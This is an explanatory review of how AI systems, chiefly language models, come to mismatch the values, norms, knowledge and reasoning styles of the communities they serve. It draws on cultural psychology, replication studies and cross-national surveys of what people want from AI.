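# Cultural misalignment between AI systems and the communities they serve: how it arises and what studies have found

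## What does it mean for an AI system to be culturally misaligned?

Cultural misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system outputs and what members of a community expect, caused by differences in values, norms, knowledge or reasoning style. Most research on it concerns language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and then tuned to answer people. Users around the world now ask these models about careers, marriages and family quarrels, but developers in only a handful of countries build them. *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022), an early general account of the problem, describes the breakdowns that occur when assumptions built into a system during development clash with the norms of the place where people use it. These breakdowns can also affect systems that don't use language. For example, a pedestrian detector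 trained on Western streets may fail in a city where people follow different norms when crossing the road.

In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text to predict each piece of text from what came before. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) point out in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* that the result is always a model of some particular variety of language, whether or not anyone has described it. In preference tuning, human or AI raters judge candidate answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Either stage can bring in the habits of particular societies, through the writers of the text or the raters of the answers.

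### Culture and its parts

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of culture. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) remarks that there have probably been more anthropological definitions than anthropologists. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of research on language technology, gives a workable definition: culture is the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that grow out of human interaction within a society and change with it.

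Culture includes knowledge, values and norms. Cultural knowledge is what people pick up through schooling or practical experience, such as what a normal breakfast looks like. A value is a belief about what is desirable, and people rank their values by importance. The ranking matters because two societies can both prize personal freedom and care for parents but differ over which comes first when they conflict. A norm is a shared, mostly unwritten rule about how people should behave in a given situation; Liu and colleagues give obedience to one's parents as an example. Norms often reflect values, and the test set in *The Culture Within* (2026) makes this link explicit by labelling each norm from a country profile with entries from a list of 19 basic values, including tradition, face and self-direction.

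Reasoning style is what people notice and count as relevant when they draw a conclusion about a situation. Psychologists contrast analytic reasoning, which focuses on objects, categories and formal rules, with holistic reasoning, which focuses on context, relations and change.

Some scholars distrust any such list of parts. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) treats culture as a process that people enact, and warns that a system which learns "cultural facts" from what people say about cultures will learn stereotypes. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 test sets and sorted their treatments of culture into four kinds: knowledge, preference, bias, and "dynamics", meaning something people perform in a particular setting. They found that most prominent test sets rely on knowledge and preference.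 The objection is a bigger problem for measuring misalignment than for defining it. A definition can refer to what members of a community expect in a given situation even if those expectations are fluid and disputed, but a test has to treat some of them as fixed to produce a score.

### A relation between an output and a community

The same answer from an AI system can suit one user's culture and be misaligned with another's. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to disagree with the boss in a meeting. According to the paper, a Dutch user would do well with direct, factual debate, and a Japanese user with an indirect approach or a private word later. The advice "Raise your objection openly and bring evidence" would therefore suit the Dutch user but mislead the Japanese user. Because the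 text alone cannot show whether the advice is misaligned, a model may need to ask where the user is. The paper separates whether an answer is right, which a reference source can often settle, from whether it is appropriate, which usually takes human judges. If the judges all come from the dominant culture, an answer may score well merely because it suits them.

*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) takes the relational view further. It argues that cultural alignment is meaningless as a property of a model and exists only in individual interactions, because users attribute cultural meaning to outputs and the cues in each prompt differ. This seems right about where a mismatch occurs, but a model can still have tendencies. Researchers can choose a community, collect many interactions, and measure how often and in which direction the answers depart from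 what fits that community. The resulting average still describes a relation between outputs and people, but it hides which interactions went wrong. A model with a good average may fail badly on the few questions its users care about most.

Mismatch also varies in degree. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) uses the term "cultural distance" for the gap between a system's defaults and everyday local practice. Users can close a moderate gap by rewording prompts and editing the output, but when the gap is large, they cannot use the system for some tasks however hard they try.

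To "expect" an answer can mean to predict it or to think it proper, and people may do one without the other. Someone who has heard the family's view many times may turn to a chatbot hoping for a different one, and could welcome an answer at odds with the community's norms. An answer can therefore be misaligned with a community without being misaligned with every person in it, and neither kind of misalignment shows by itself that the answer was bad.

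### One question, four kinds of mismatch

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, wrote ten personal dilemmas to put to chatbots. One is about what an eldest child should do after receiving a career opportunity abroad that would transform their future. The parents are ageing and need regular support, and the younger siblings cannot manage alone. Relatives and the community say the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will be fine, but the child can see they are struggling.

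A hypothetical user lives in a district with no residential care for old people and belongs to a community that shares the relatives' view. A first draft of an answer proposes using the new salary to pay for a good care home nearby, but no such home exists. The draft also leaves out the cousins and neighbours who would ordinarily take on part of the work in this district. This is a mismatch of *knowledge*, with some facts wrong and others missing, and supplying the correct facts repairs it.

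A second draft gets the local arrangements right. It still tells the user to go, because people owe it to themselves to grow, and it treats the parents' care as a problem to solve before leaving. Nothing in it is false. The relatives also want the user to do well, but they put the parents first, so the mismatch is one of *values*. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that AI development assumes a person is a bounded individual with measurable preferences. She contrasts this with traditions such as the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which ties rights and responsibilities to communal interdependence. Someone who thinks that way would find it odd to begin by asking what they really want.

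Suppose a third draft gives the parents' care the weight it has in this community and suggests postponing the move for a year, but then advises the user to ask the parents bluntly tonight whether they can cope. If parents there are supposed to decline help before accepting it, and an aunt or uncle is supposed to raise such matters, the advice breaks a *rule of conduct*. The chatbot can also break such a rule through its own manners, for instance by criticizing the parents to their child or by addressing the user too casually. Dev and colleagues give the small example of a literal translation of "no worries", which would be out of place in a formal Japanese business email because the setting calls for honorific language.

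A fourth draft recommends a course the whole family could accept, and in a suitable tone. It lists the advantages and drawbacks of "go" and "stay" in two columns and picks the option with the better total. The family might have started with how the move would change each relationship in the household over the coming years, and looked for a way to keep both obligations. Only the *reasoning* is unfamiliar here, so they may agree with the conclusion and still find the argument for it inadequate.

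Real answers mix these faults, and one can cause another. For example, a model with no information about how parents decline help will probably give tactless advice about it. But tactless advice doesn't show that a model lacks the information, because it may state a norm correctly when asked and still ignore that norm when giving advice. Dev and colleagues therefore treat a test of what a model knows as fundamentally different from a test of what it does. Whether a draft is faulty also depends on the community. The first draft might be just what the user hoped for in a community where grown children ordinarily move away and paid carers are easy to find.

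### Factual error, weak language and prejudice

An answer that misstates the visa fee for the job abroad is wrong for users from any community. Factual error overlaps with cultural misalignment only in the knowledge mismatch, where facts about a community's own life are missing or wrong. The other three kinds can occur in an answer with no false statements. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an evaluation of AI-generated stories by members of five African communities, describes a further case, in which a story uses a correct local name in an otherwise generic narrative. Participants called such stories generic rather than factually incorrect.

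Poor performance in a language is also distinct from cultural misalignment. A model may write clumsy Hindi but give well-judged advice, or write flawless Hindi but give advice its reader finds alien. The second case may do more harm because, as Dev and colleagues warn, fluent conversation in a local language can give users a false sense of the system's competence. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that models often transfer linguistic form between languages effectively, but that subtle cues such as polite indirectness do not reliably survive translation. The two faults overlap when a model addresses someone with the wrong pronoun or honorific, which is both a language mistake and a breach of manners. Prabhakaran and colleagues draw the boundary more widely, counting a virtual assistant's failure to understand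 a dialect among the harms of cultural incongruency.

Prejudice is hostility towards a group or a demeaning belief about it. An answer can be culturally misaligned without being prejudiced, like the second draft above, which insults nobody. A stereotype can make an answer both. If a chatbot learns which country the eldest child comes from and concludes that such a person must obey their parents, it has reduced a community to a caricature and may also have misjudged what the user expects. An output that disparages a low-status caste might match what many members of a community expect, which would make it prejudiced but culturally aligned. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) treats safety (avoiding harmful outputs), consistency with accepted human norms, and consistency with cultural norms as separate dimensions, so an output can satisfy one while violating another.

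### Which community?

The community in the definition may be a nation, people who share a language, an ethnic or religious group within one country, or a looser group. *CultureBank* (2024), a database of cultural descriptions from online communities, includes "Californian", "Asian American" and "international students" as well as "American".

Van Liemt and colleagues asked 5,629 adults in 13 countries to pick, from a list of 19 identities, the three that mattered most to their culture. Respondents chose religion or tradition (48%) and family (39%) more often than nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality. The country samples are uneven, with only 56 respondents in Cameroon. The Indian and Nigerian questionnaires were in English, which excluded people who do not read English.

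Culture also varies within nations. In *Common to Whom?* (2026), people in five regions of India answered questions about everyday culture, and their answers agreed across all five regions on only 39.4% of the questions. In other places, culture crosses national borders. Plum and colleagues describe Luxembourg, which has three official languages, a large foreign population and many workers who commute daily from France, Belgium and Germany.

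Most studies still group people by nation, largely for practical reasons. *InsideOut* (2025) defends this choice because earlier work in social science and AI does the same, and because national institutions shape the values of almost everyone in a society. The method also extends easily to more countries. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that states are political constructions, shaped by colonization and migration, and that countries contain many cultures. They would keep the nation as one layer among several. Researchers who use other social categories have tended to choose those prominent in Western debates about diversity, and so have often missed caste, according to *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field.

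Studies focus on nations mainly because of the data available on human values. Ordinary psychology samples are of limited use because they come mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Van Liemt and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of participants in the field come from populations making up 12% of humanity. Studies now usually compare language models with human data from two sources that have wider coverage.

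The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about family, religion, authority, gender roles and politics. It is repeated in waves, the seventh of which ran from 2017 to 2022. Researchers can put the same questions to a model, or compare its advice with a country's average answer, as Jeripity Venkata does. The Hofstede dimensions, named after the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, are national scores on a few broad traits, including individualism and power distance. Power distance is the degree to which people accept that power is unequally shared, and it is the trait behind the contrast between Dutch and Japanese meetings. Hofstede scores and national averages from the World Values Survey describe countries, not individuals. When a study reports that a model is misaligned with India on such a measure, it has found that the model differs from an Indian average. In a country divided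 on the question, few people may hold the average view.

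## How do norms and reasoning styles differ between societies, and how do they shape expectations?

Cultural psychologists compare how people in different societies see themselves, reason and behave. Much of their work contrasts North Americans with people in China, Japan and Korea, so its findings may not hold in Nigeria or Brazil. Researchers who study cultural misalignment in AI have borrowed concepts and tasks from this work, so any weakness in the human experiments carries over into their own.

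### Independent and interdependent selves

In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama (1991) argued that ideas of the self differ between cultures. People with an *independent* self see themselves as separate individuals whose own abilities, wishes and opinions explain what they do. They aim to discover and express what is distinctive about them. People with an *interdependent* self see themselves through their relations to others, and aim to fit in and meet their obligations. They have private wishes and opinions too, but in many situations they put the relationship first and regard holding back as a sign of maturity. Markus and Kitayama associated the independent self with the United States and many Western European cultures, and the interdependent self with Japan and other Asian cultures, as well as African, Latin American and many southern European ones.

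Markus and Kitayama illustrate the difference with an invented scene about lunch. An American host asks a friend what he wants in his sandwich, and the friend says turkey. Both assume that a guest has preferences and ought to state them. A guest from Japan might be puzzled by the question and answer "I don't know", because he expects the host to work out what he would like. A host who shared that expectation would say that she had made him a turkey sandwich because he mentioned last week that he liked turkey. The scene isn't evidence for their theory, but it shows how a friendly question can be awkward when host and guest disagree about who should know the answer.

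The same contrast underlies direct and indirect communication. In direct communication, speakers say what is on their minds and can't expect others to understand them if they don't. In indirect communication, listeners infer what the speaker wants from hints and from what they already know. Markus and Kitayama list directness among the tasks of an independent self and indirectness among those of an interdependent self. The pairing appears in a table of hypothesized differences that they call highly simplified, so it is a prediction that still needs its own test.

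In the research on morality they review, Miller, Bersoff and Harwood found that Indians were far more likely than Americans to regard responding to other people's needs as an objective moral obligation.

A later finding about Indians and choice has replicated less well. Savani, Markus and colleagues asked people to recall things they had done and say whether each was a choice. Indians called 61% of their personal actions choices, against 71% of their actions involving other people, while Americans made no such distinction. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 published experiments with thousands of participants, ran this experiment again with 122 people in Indian university laboratories and found 63% for both kinds of action.

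Societies also differ in how strictly people enforce norms. The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a society *tight* if its norms are strong and people tolerate little deviation from them, and *loose* if its norms are weaker and people tolerate more. Two societies might both expect juniors not to contradict seniors in public, but people in the tighter one would disapprove more strongly of a junior who did. If users apply the same standards to software, those in tight societies will probably object more when a chatbot is impolite.

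### Analytic and holistic reasoning

In *Culture and Systems of Thought* (2001), Nisbett, Peng and colleagues proposed that East Asians tend to think holistically and Westerners analytically. A holistic thinker explains events by the relations between an object and its surroundings, while an analytic thinker applies rules about the object's category. When two claims seem to contradict each other, a holistic thinker looks for a middle way that keeps something of both, while an analytic thinker tries to work out which one is false.

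Nisbett and colleagues trace these styles to social life. A person with many role obligations has reason to watch other people and the situation closely. This habit of attention affects what the person believes about causes, and those beliefs favour some ways of reasoning over others. The researchers compare ancient China, where people discouraged open debate within the group, with ancient Greece, where ordinary citizens argued in the marketplace and the assembly. They present this account of origins as speculation, and it could be wrong even if the modern differences are real.

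The simplest of the classic tasks asks which two of three things go together, for example a seagull, the sky and a dog. Neither pairing is a mistake, since the seagull and the dog are both animals and the seagull flies in the sky. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes human results in which Americans tend to pair the animals and East Asians tend to pair the seagull with the sky. The paper gives the same task to language models.

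In a study by Masuda and Nisbett, described in a review by Nisbett and colleagues, Japanese and American participants watched animated underwater scenes and then reported what they had seen. Americans usually began with the most prominent fish ("what looked like a trout"), while Japanese participants usually began with the setting ("a lake or pond"). The two groups mentioned details of the main fish equally often, but the Japanese participants made about 70% more statements about the background and about twice as many about relations involving inanimate parts of the scene, such as a fish swimming past seaweed. In a later memory test, changing the background behind a fish made Japanese participants worse at recognizing it but did not affect the Americans.

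Other experiments ask people to explain someone's conduct. When Morris and Peng collected explanations of events such as mass murders, Americans focused almost entirely on the murderer's mental instability and other personal failings, while Chinese participants also speculated about the circumstances and about society. Chinese participants attributed even the movements of cartoon fish to outside forces more often than Americans did. Explanations of physical events differed in the same way, but only when the cause was unclear. For simple cases such as levers and colliding billiard balls, the two groups' explanations were almost identical. This suggests that reasoning style matters most where a question leaves room for interpretation, as questions about families and careers usually do.

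A related experiment measured how readily people infer someone's beliefs from behaviour the person did not choose. Miyamoto and Kitayama gave students an essay for or against the death penalty, told them the writer had been assigned that side, and asked what the writer really thought. On a 15-point scale, Americans placed the two writers about 7.5 points apart, and Japanese students placed them a little over 2 points apart. Only 58 Americans and 49 Japanese took part. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,197 people, the overall gap was about 6.5 points. This shows that the tendency is widespread, but not whether Americans are more prone to it, because the figure is an average over all participants.

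Norenzayan and colleagues contrasted formal with intuitive reasoning by showing participants a target, such as a drawing of a flower, and two sets of four flowers. Every flower in one set shared a single feature with the target, such as the length of its stem. The flowers in the other set shared no single feature with it but looked more like it overall. When asked which set the target *belonged to*, European Americans and East Asians both followed the single-feature rule about 70% of the time. When asked which set it was *more similar to*, European Americans followed the rule 69% of the time, Asian Americans 46%, and East Asians 41%. So East Asians could use the rule as readily as European Americans, but did so less often when judging similarity. About 18 people in each cultural group answered the similarity question.

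Klein and colleagues ran this task with 7,396 people and found a large effect of wording, with 64% of answers following the rule for "belongs to" and 44% for "similar to". This doesn't confirm the cultural finding, because they compared the two wordings across all participants, whereas the original researchers compared cultural groups under each wording. If anything, the result raises doubt about the original finding. European Americans ignored the wording in the first study, yet the effect in the pooled sample was larger than among the original East Asian participants. Many people in the pool were probably Westerners, since about 70% of the participants analysed in another experiment from the same batch took the test in English. Pooled figures can't show how Westerners responded, but these would be surprising if Westerners ignored the wording entirely.

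The Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report* lists published responses from several of the original researchers, including Norenzayan. Miyamoto and Kitayama describe the cultural differences in the essay task as "systematic and multifaceted" in the title of their response.

For a more direct check, a team compared adults in the United States and China in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*. Only 5 of the 12 tasks gave robust differences in the predicted direction, as some of the same researchers report in a follow-up with children, *Cognitive diversity in context* (Carstensen, Cao and colleagues, 2024). They note that this success rate is in line with large replication projects elsewhere in psychology. The expected differences appeared in tasks such as describing a scene and explaining conduct, but not in choosing between common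 and unusual objects, a task earlier researchers had used to show that Americans prefer uniqueness. The team suspects that adults may not have cared enough about the digital dinosaur stickers, which replaced the original study's pens, to make a meaningful choice.

In the follow-up, Carstensen and colleagues recruited 240 children aged 3 to 12. American children mentioned the focal object first in 86% of their scene descriptions and Chinese children in 81%. The difference is in the predicted direction but too small to identify a child's country from a description. Chinese children also gave more explanations based on the situation (an average of 0.82 per story, against 0.58 for American children). The two groups didn't differ in whether they preferred solutions based on objects or on relations between objects. Contrary to the classic finding, more Chinese children (76%) than American children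 (61%) chose the uniquely coloured sticker.

Even the scene task doesn't work with every group. *The Communication of Culturally Dominant Modes of Attention from Parents to Children*, a comparison of Canadian and Japanese families, treats the task as reliable for adults but found no cultural difference at any age among children who described the scenes alone. The authors suspect the task was too hard for children because it relies on memory and speech. On this evidence, the findings on scene description and the explanation of conduct are the most reliable, while the flower task is much weaker evidence of a cultural difference.

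### Averages, regions and change

Na and others, cited by Carstensen and colleagues, used 10 measures of independent or interdependent orientation and 10 of analytic or holistic thinking. They found little evidence that consistent differences between individuals explain the differences between groups. Knowing that someone puts family first therefore doesn't let us confidently predict that they will make a holistic pairing, such as a seagull with the sky. This fits poorly with the theory that social life shapes reasoning, because one would expect the most interdependent people to be the most holistic.

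Defenders can answer that the theory was never about personality. Markus and Kitayama presented the two selves as tendencies that appear across a culture's members as a whole. They warned that many individuals depart from these tendencies, such as artists, who may call themselves nonconformist in both Japan and America. On this view, a culture's habits could lie in its shared practices even if no single member had every habit. That seems a fair defence of the group findings, but it doesn't justify an AI system using a user's nationality to guess how they reason.

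A different problem with the Hofstede scores is that the original ones came from questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970. The management scholar Brendan McSweeney objected that the staff of one company cannot represent a nation, and that Hofstede had assumed the uniform national culture he claimed to find. Hofstede replied that using a single employer was an advantage because the respondents had similar jobs in the same company, so the remaining differences were likely to be national. This reply supports the ranking of countries better than it supports using the scores to describe each population. Carstensen and colleagues add that attempts to measure individualism and collectivism in individual people have often been unreliable.

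Regions and groups within a country differ as well. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, note that some regions of China are more independent and less interdependent than others. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues have linked such differences to farming, because growing rice traditionally required neighbours to share water and labour more than growing wheat did. Ge and colleagues also review research finding that African Americans tend to combine independent and interdependent views of the self. Markus and Kitayama suspected that the view of the self they had described as typically American fitted white middle-class men best, and they pointed to Quakers and many small towns as American communities that value interdependence.

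In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues found that effect sizes varied more with the effect under study than with the sample or setting. This doesn't necessarily mean that populations matter little, because most of the 28 effects had nothing to do with culture. Many participants were also in university laboratories (about 60% in the experiment on choices), and students in different countries may resemble one another more than they resemble their compatriots.

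Researchers disagree about how stable these patterns are. Nisbett and colleagues see modern counterparts to differences between ancient Greece and ancient China, which implies that the patterns can last for millennia. Markus and Kitayama raise the possibility that the independent self is mainly a product of late industrial capitalism, in which case it could spread or fade with economic conditions. Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* that one person can have more than one cultural identity and that different situations activate different ones. If they are right, the same student in Shanghai might want blunt criticism of an essay and tactful advice about a grandparent. A label such as "Chinese user" would then be too coarse to describe even one person.

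### From a cultural model to a mismatch

Ge and colleagues use the term *cultural model* for the unspoken assumptions that people draw from local practices, relationships, institutions and objects. (It has nothing to do with a language model.) These assumptions direct attention, give actions their meaning and guide behaviour. Together with the findings above, this suggests how an answer from an AI system could come to strike someone as wrong:

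1. People acquire a cultural model by taking part in the life of their community.
2. Their cultural model affects which considerations they find relevant, what they think a complete answer contains, and what tone they find proper.
3. They bring these expectations to a conversation with an AI system.
4. When an answer departs from them, they find it rude, evasive, cold or beside the point.

Suppose the eldest child with the job offer abroad grew up in a household where relatives settle such matters together. When the child describes the situation, a chatbot replies, "What do *you* want?", much as the host asked about the sandwich. The child had hoped the chatbot would work out from the story what was at stake, and may conclude that it missed the point. Conversely, a user who expects direct speech may think the chatbot is dodging the question if it talks at length about everyone's feelings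 and never gives a recommendation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people acquire these habits through social life. In *The influence of culture*, Nisbett and Miyamoto review research indicating that taking part in different social practices shifts perception, both temporarily and in the long run. How children pick up the habits is less clear. One proposal is that American mothers direct a child's attention to particular objects while Japanese mothers use more relational play, but Carstensen and colleagues say that researchers have not yet documented such everyday settings well.

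The best evidence about what people find relevant comes from a study in which Choi, Dalal and Kim-Prieto gave participants a detective story and a long list of facts, and asked which facts were irrelevant to solving the mystery. Nisbett and colleagues report that Koreans ruled out far fewer facts than European Americans did, with Asian Americans in between. An answer to an eldest child's question that never mentions the younger siblings might therefore seem focused to one reader and incomplete to another.

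Considering more factors can also mislead people. In another of the studies they review, participants read about a kind and religious student who was late to deliver a sermon and passed a man asking for help. Koreans and Americans who weren't told the ending both estimated about an 80% chance that he would help. Among those told that he had not helped, Americans said they would still have guessed about 80%, whereas Koreans said they would have guessed about 50% and reported little surprise. The Koreans had so many possible causes in mind that they found it easy to believe they had expected the outcome.

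The evidence is weaker for differences in how complete people expect an answer to be and what tone they expect. The detective story study tested which facts people keep under consideration, but didn't ask them what a good answer should contain. The prediction that some users want answers to address what they leave unsaid, while others want to state their wishes and get a plain reply, comes from Markus and Kitayama's list of hypothesized differences.

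It is also unclear whether people hold a chatbot to the standards they apply to a host or an aunt. Ge and colleagues found preliminary evidence in surveys that people draw on their cultural models when they imagine an ideal AI, but imagining a future system is quite different from reacting to a paragraph of advice. Markus and Kitayama write that people with interdependent selves are attentive mainly to members of their in-group, such as relatives or long-standing colleagues, and expect the same from them. A user who regards a chatbot as an outsider may therefore not expect it to guess their wishes.

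These experiments did not test whether an unfamiliar style makes a bad impression, so that step is an inference. The participants who watched the fish described what they saw, but nobody asked them whether another person's description seemed cold or irrelevant. People can notice an unfamiliar style without minding it, and they can dislike an answer because it is too long or badly translated. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to write the same advice in two styles, show both versions to people in two societies, and ask how polite, warm and complete each seemed. If culture is the cause, the preferred version should differ between the societies.

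## What do people in different societies want from AI?

Ge and colleagues tested whether people's views of the self also shape what they want from AI. They reasoned that people who see the self as independent treat the environment as a background to act on, and so would want to control an AI system. People who see the self as interdependent accept influence from the environment, and so might want a connection with the system and mind less if it acted on its own.

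They first ran a pilot survey of 373 people to check the premise about the environment. Respondents chose from seven pictures, ranging from an environment that strongly influences the person (1) to a person who strongly influences the environment (7). When asked to choose the ideal, European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62.

### Control and connection

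The main survey had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six imagined AI applications, for home management, well-being, teamwork, education, wildlife conservation or manufacturing. They then rated on five-point scales how important it was for people to control what the AI did and to feel connected to it.

Both European Americans and Chinese respondents wanted control, but Chinese respondents wanted somewhat less of it (3.72 on average, compared with 4.21). The two groups differed much more on connection, which Chinese respondents rated at 3.81 and European Americans at 2.61. African Americans were close to European Americans on control (4.08) and between the other two groups on connection (3.13).

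Respondents also made nine either/or choices about their ideal AI. In each pair, one option gave the AI more capacity to influence people.

| Share who wanted an AI that... (calculated from averages in Ge and colleagues) | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs care as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
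| takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| has a tangible form, such as a body | 28% | 34% | 66% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| acts spontaneously | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Group membership accounted for 5% of the variation in ratings of control, 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices combined. The 33% is large for survey research, but the 5% is small enough that a respondent's group is a poor predictor of how much control they wanted.

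The groups were not well matched. Chinese respondents averaged 32 years old, compared with 40 for European Americans and 37 for African Americans, and 70% were men, compared with 46% and 52%. They also reported higher positions on the income scale. When Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, the gaps between Chinese and European American respondents barely changed (0.44 for control and 1.25 for connection). Translation might still have affected the answers, since the Chinese respondents answered in Chinese. But it can't explain why African Americans rated connection half a point higher than European Americans, because both groups answered in English and came from the same survey platform.

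A more serious problem is that the main survey did not measure anyone's view of the self, and the pilot, which did, used different people. Ge and colleagues therefore showed that the groups differ in how they view the self and in how much connection they want, not that the respondents with the most interdependent outlook wanted the most connection. People in China might have given much the same answers if they were simply more enthusiastic about AI.

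The last choice in the table, about whose terms an AI should follow, comes up in practice when a device at home offers help that nobody requested, such as a smart speaker reminding a grandmother to take her pills. In their review of earlier research in *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) write that people in collectivist settings may see such help as care, while people in more individualistic ones may find it invasive.

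Their own evidence comes from interviews with 33 designers, developers and researchers who make these devices at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, most of whom worked on products for India and the UK. The interviewees had seen the same behaviour come across as care in one household and interference in another, and they adjusted its tone and timing and gave users ways to refuse. Some treated a user's long silence as a sign of discomfort. It may be, but a silent user might also be satisfied or out of the room, and the interviews can't show which.

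### Chatbots as company

Several researchers have compared attitudes to social chatbots, which people use for conversation and companionship, in East Asia and the West. Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine asked students at a Canadian university how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger or a chatbot. Students of East Asian and of European descent both expected to enjoy talking to the friend most and the chatbot least. But the gap between their ratings of the friend and the chatbot was smaller among students of East Asian descent (1.6 standard deviations) than among those of European descent (2.85). In a second study, adults in China and Japan were also more favourable to social chatbots than adults in the United States.

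Folk and colleagues attribute the difference to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in nonhuman things, which was stronger among the East Asian participants. Greater exposure to technology did not fully account for the difference, according to a PsyPost news report on the research, *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) likewise found that Chinese users approached these systems more socially and expressively, while American users concentrated on tasks.

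A larger experiment with a real chatbot weakens the East–West account. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own languages. Participants then rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

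Japan and South Korea are in the lower group with the United States and Germany, which would be surprising if East Asians were generally more inclined to anthropomorphize technology. These four are the wealthiest of the ten countries, so wealth may matter more here than whether a country is Eastern or Western. China was not in the experiment and could differ from its neighbours. The attitudes that Folk and colleagues found could be real even if their explanation is wrong, because someone can find a chatbot mechanical and still enjoy its company.

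In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of the chatbot. The most humanlike version had a personal name, wrote informally, varied its response speed, showed warmth and asked social follow-up questions. Across the six countries, people rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version. Within individual countries, the increase was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. With 400 people per country spread over four versions, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. Humanlike design also did not raise trust in every country, and the researchers warn that a feature that builds trust in one country may reduce it in another.

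### Accuracy and things AI should never depict

People in many countries want AI to be accurate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people across 75 countries described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the answers, followed by a helpful and friendly manner, in 23%.

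But respondents meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts or peer-reviewed science. Others wanted every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted views that experts reject or that people find offensive. One asked for impartiality because of "the strong influence that powerful countries with big economies have". A model that always follows expert consensus would satisfy the first group but might look biased to the respondent who was worried about powerful countries.

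Respondents disagreed about whether AI should be humanlike. Of the 229 who mentioned human-likeness, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it, and the rest were mixed or unclear. One wrote that even false compassion would go a long way, while another found a humanlike AI "very creepy". So in any country, some people will probably dislike an AI whose manner suits the average user there.

The global survey by van Liemt and colleagues supports the finding on accuracy. Respondents considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result, across countries and whether or not they knew generative AI well. Participants in PRISM likewise often asked that an AI admit when it doesn't know. On this evidence, a system asked to describe an unfamiliar ritual would do better to decline than to invent the details.

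Van Liemt and colleagues also asked whether any aspects of respondents' culture should never appear in generative AI tools. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where the sample was very small. The United Arab Emirates (42%) and Italy (41%) came next, although few theories of culture would group them together. The researchers describe a "significant global consensus" that generative AI should stay out of some cultural domains. Their figures don't support that wording, since no country had a majority who said yes, and between 21% and 36% of respondents in each were unsure.

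Those who said yes gave examples involving religion and tradition in every country, including prayers in Nigeria and ancestral libations in Cameroon. Some Americans named slavery and some Germans named Hitler. A Brazilian respondent objected to depicting samba and Carnival "in a commercial and decontextualized manner". This complaint is mainly about how they are depicted, so a developer would be wrong to read it as a ban on depicting Carnival.

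### How much of the variation is cultural?

Countries, and the samples researchers draw from them, differ in more than culture. All the Nigerian respondents in the survey by van Liemt and colleagues were under 35, whereas over 40% of the German ones were 45 or older, so a difference between the two countries' answers might partly be a difference between younger and older people. Respondents also differed in their experience with AI. In India and Nigeria, 48% said they were quite familiar with generative AI, compared with 9% in Japan.

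The most direct attempt to separate these influences is *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 4,641 people in the United States, the UK, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands about using chatbots for emotional support. The share who had done so ranged from 20% in France to 59% in the UK. The UK figure is probably a poor estimate of use among the British public, because about a quarter of the British users in the sample held doctorates.

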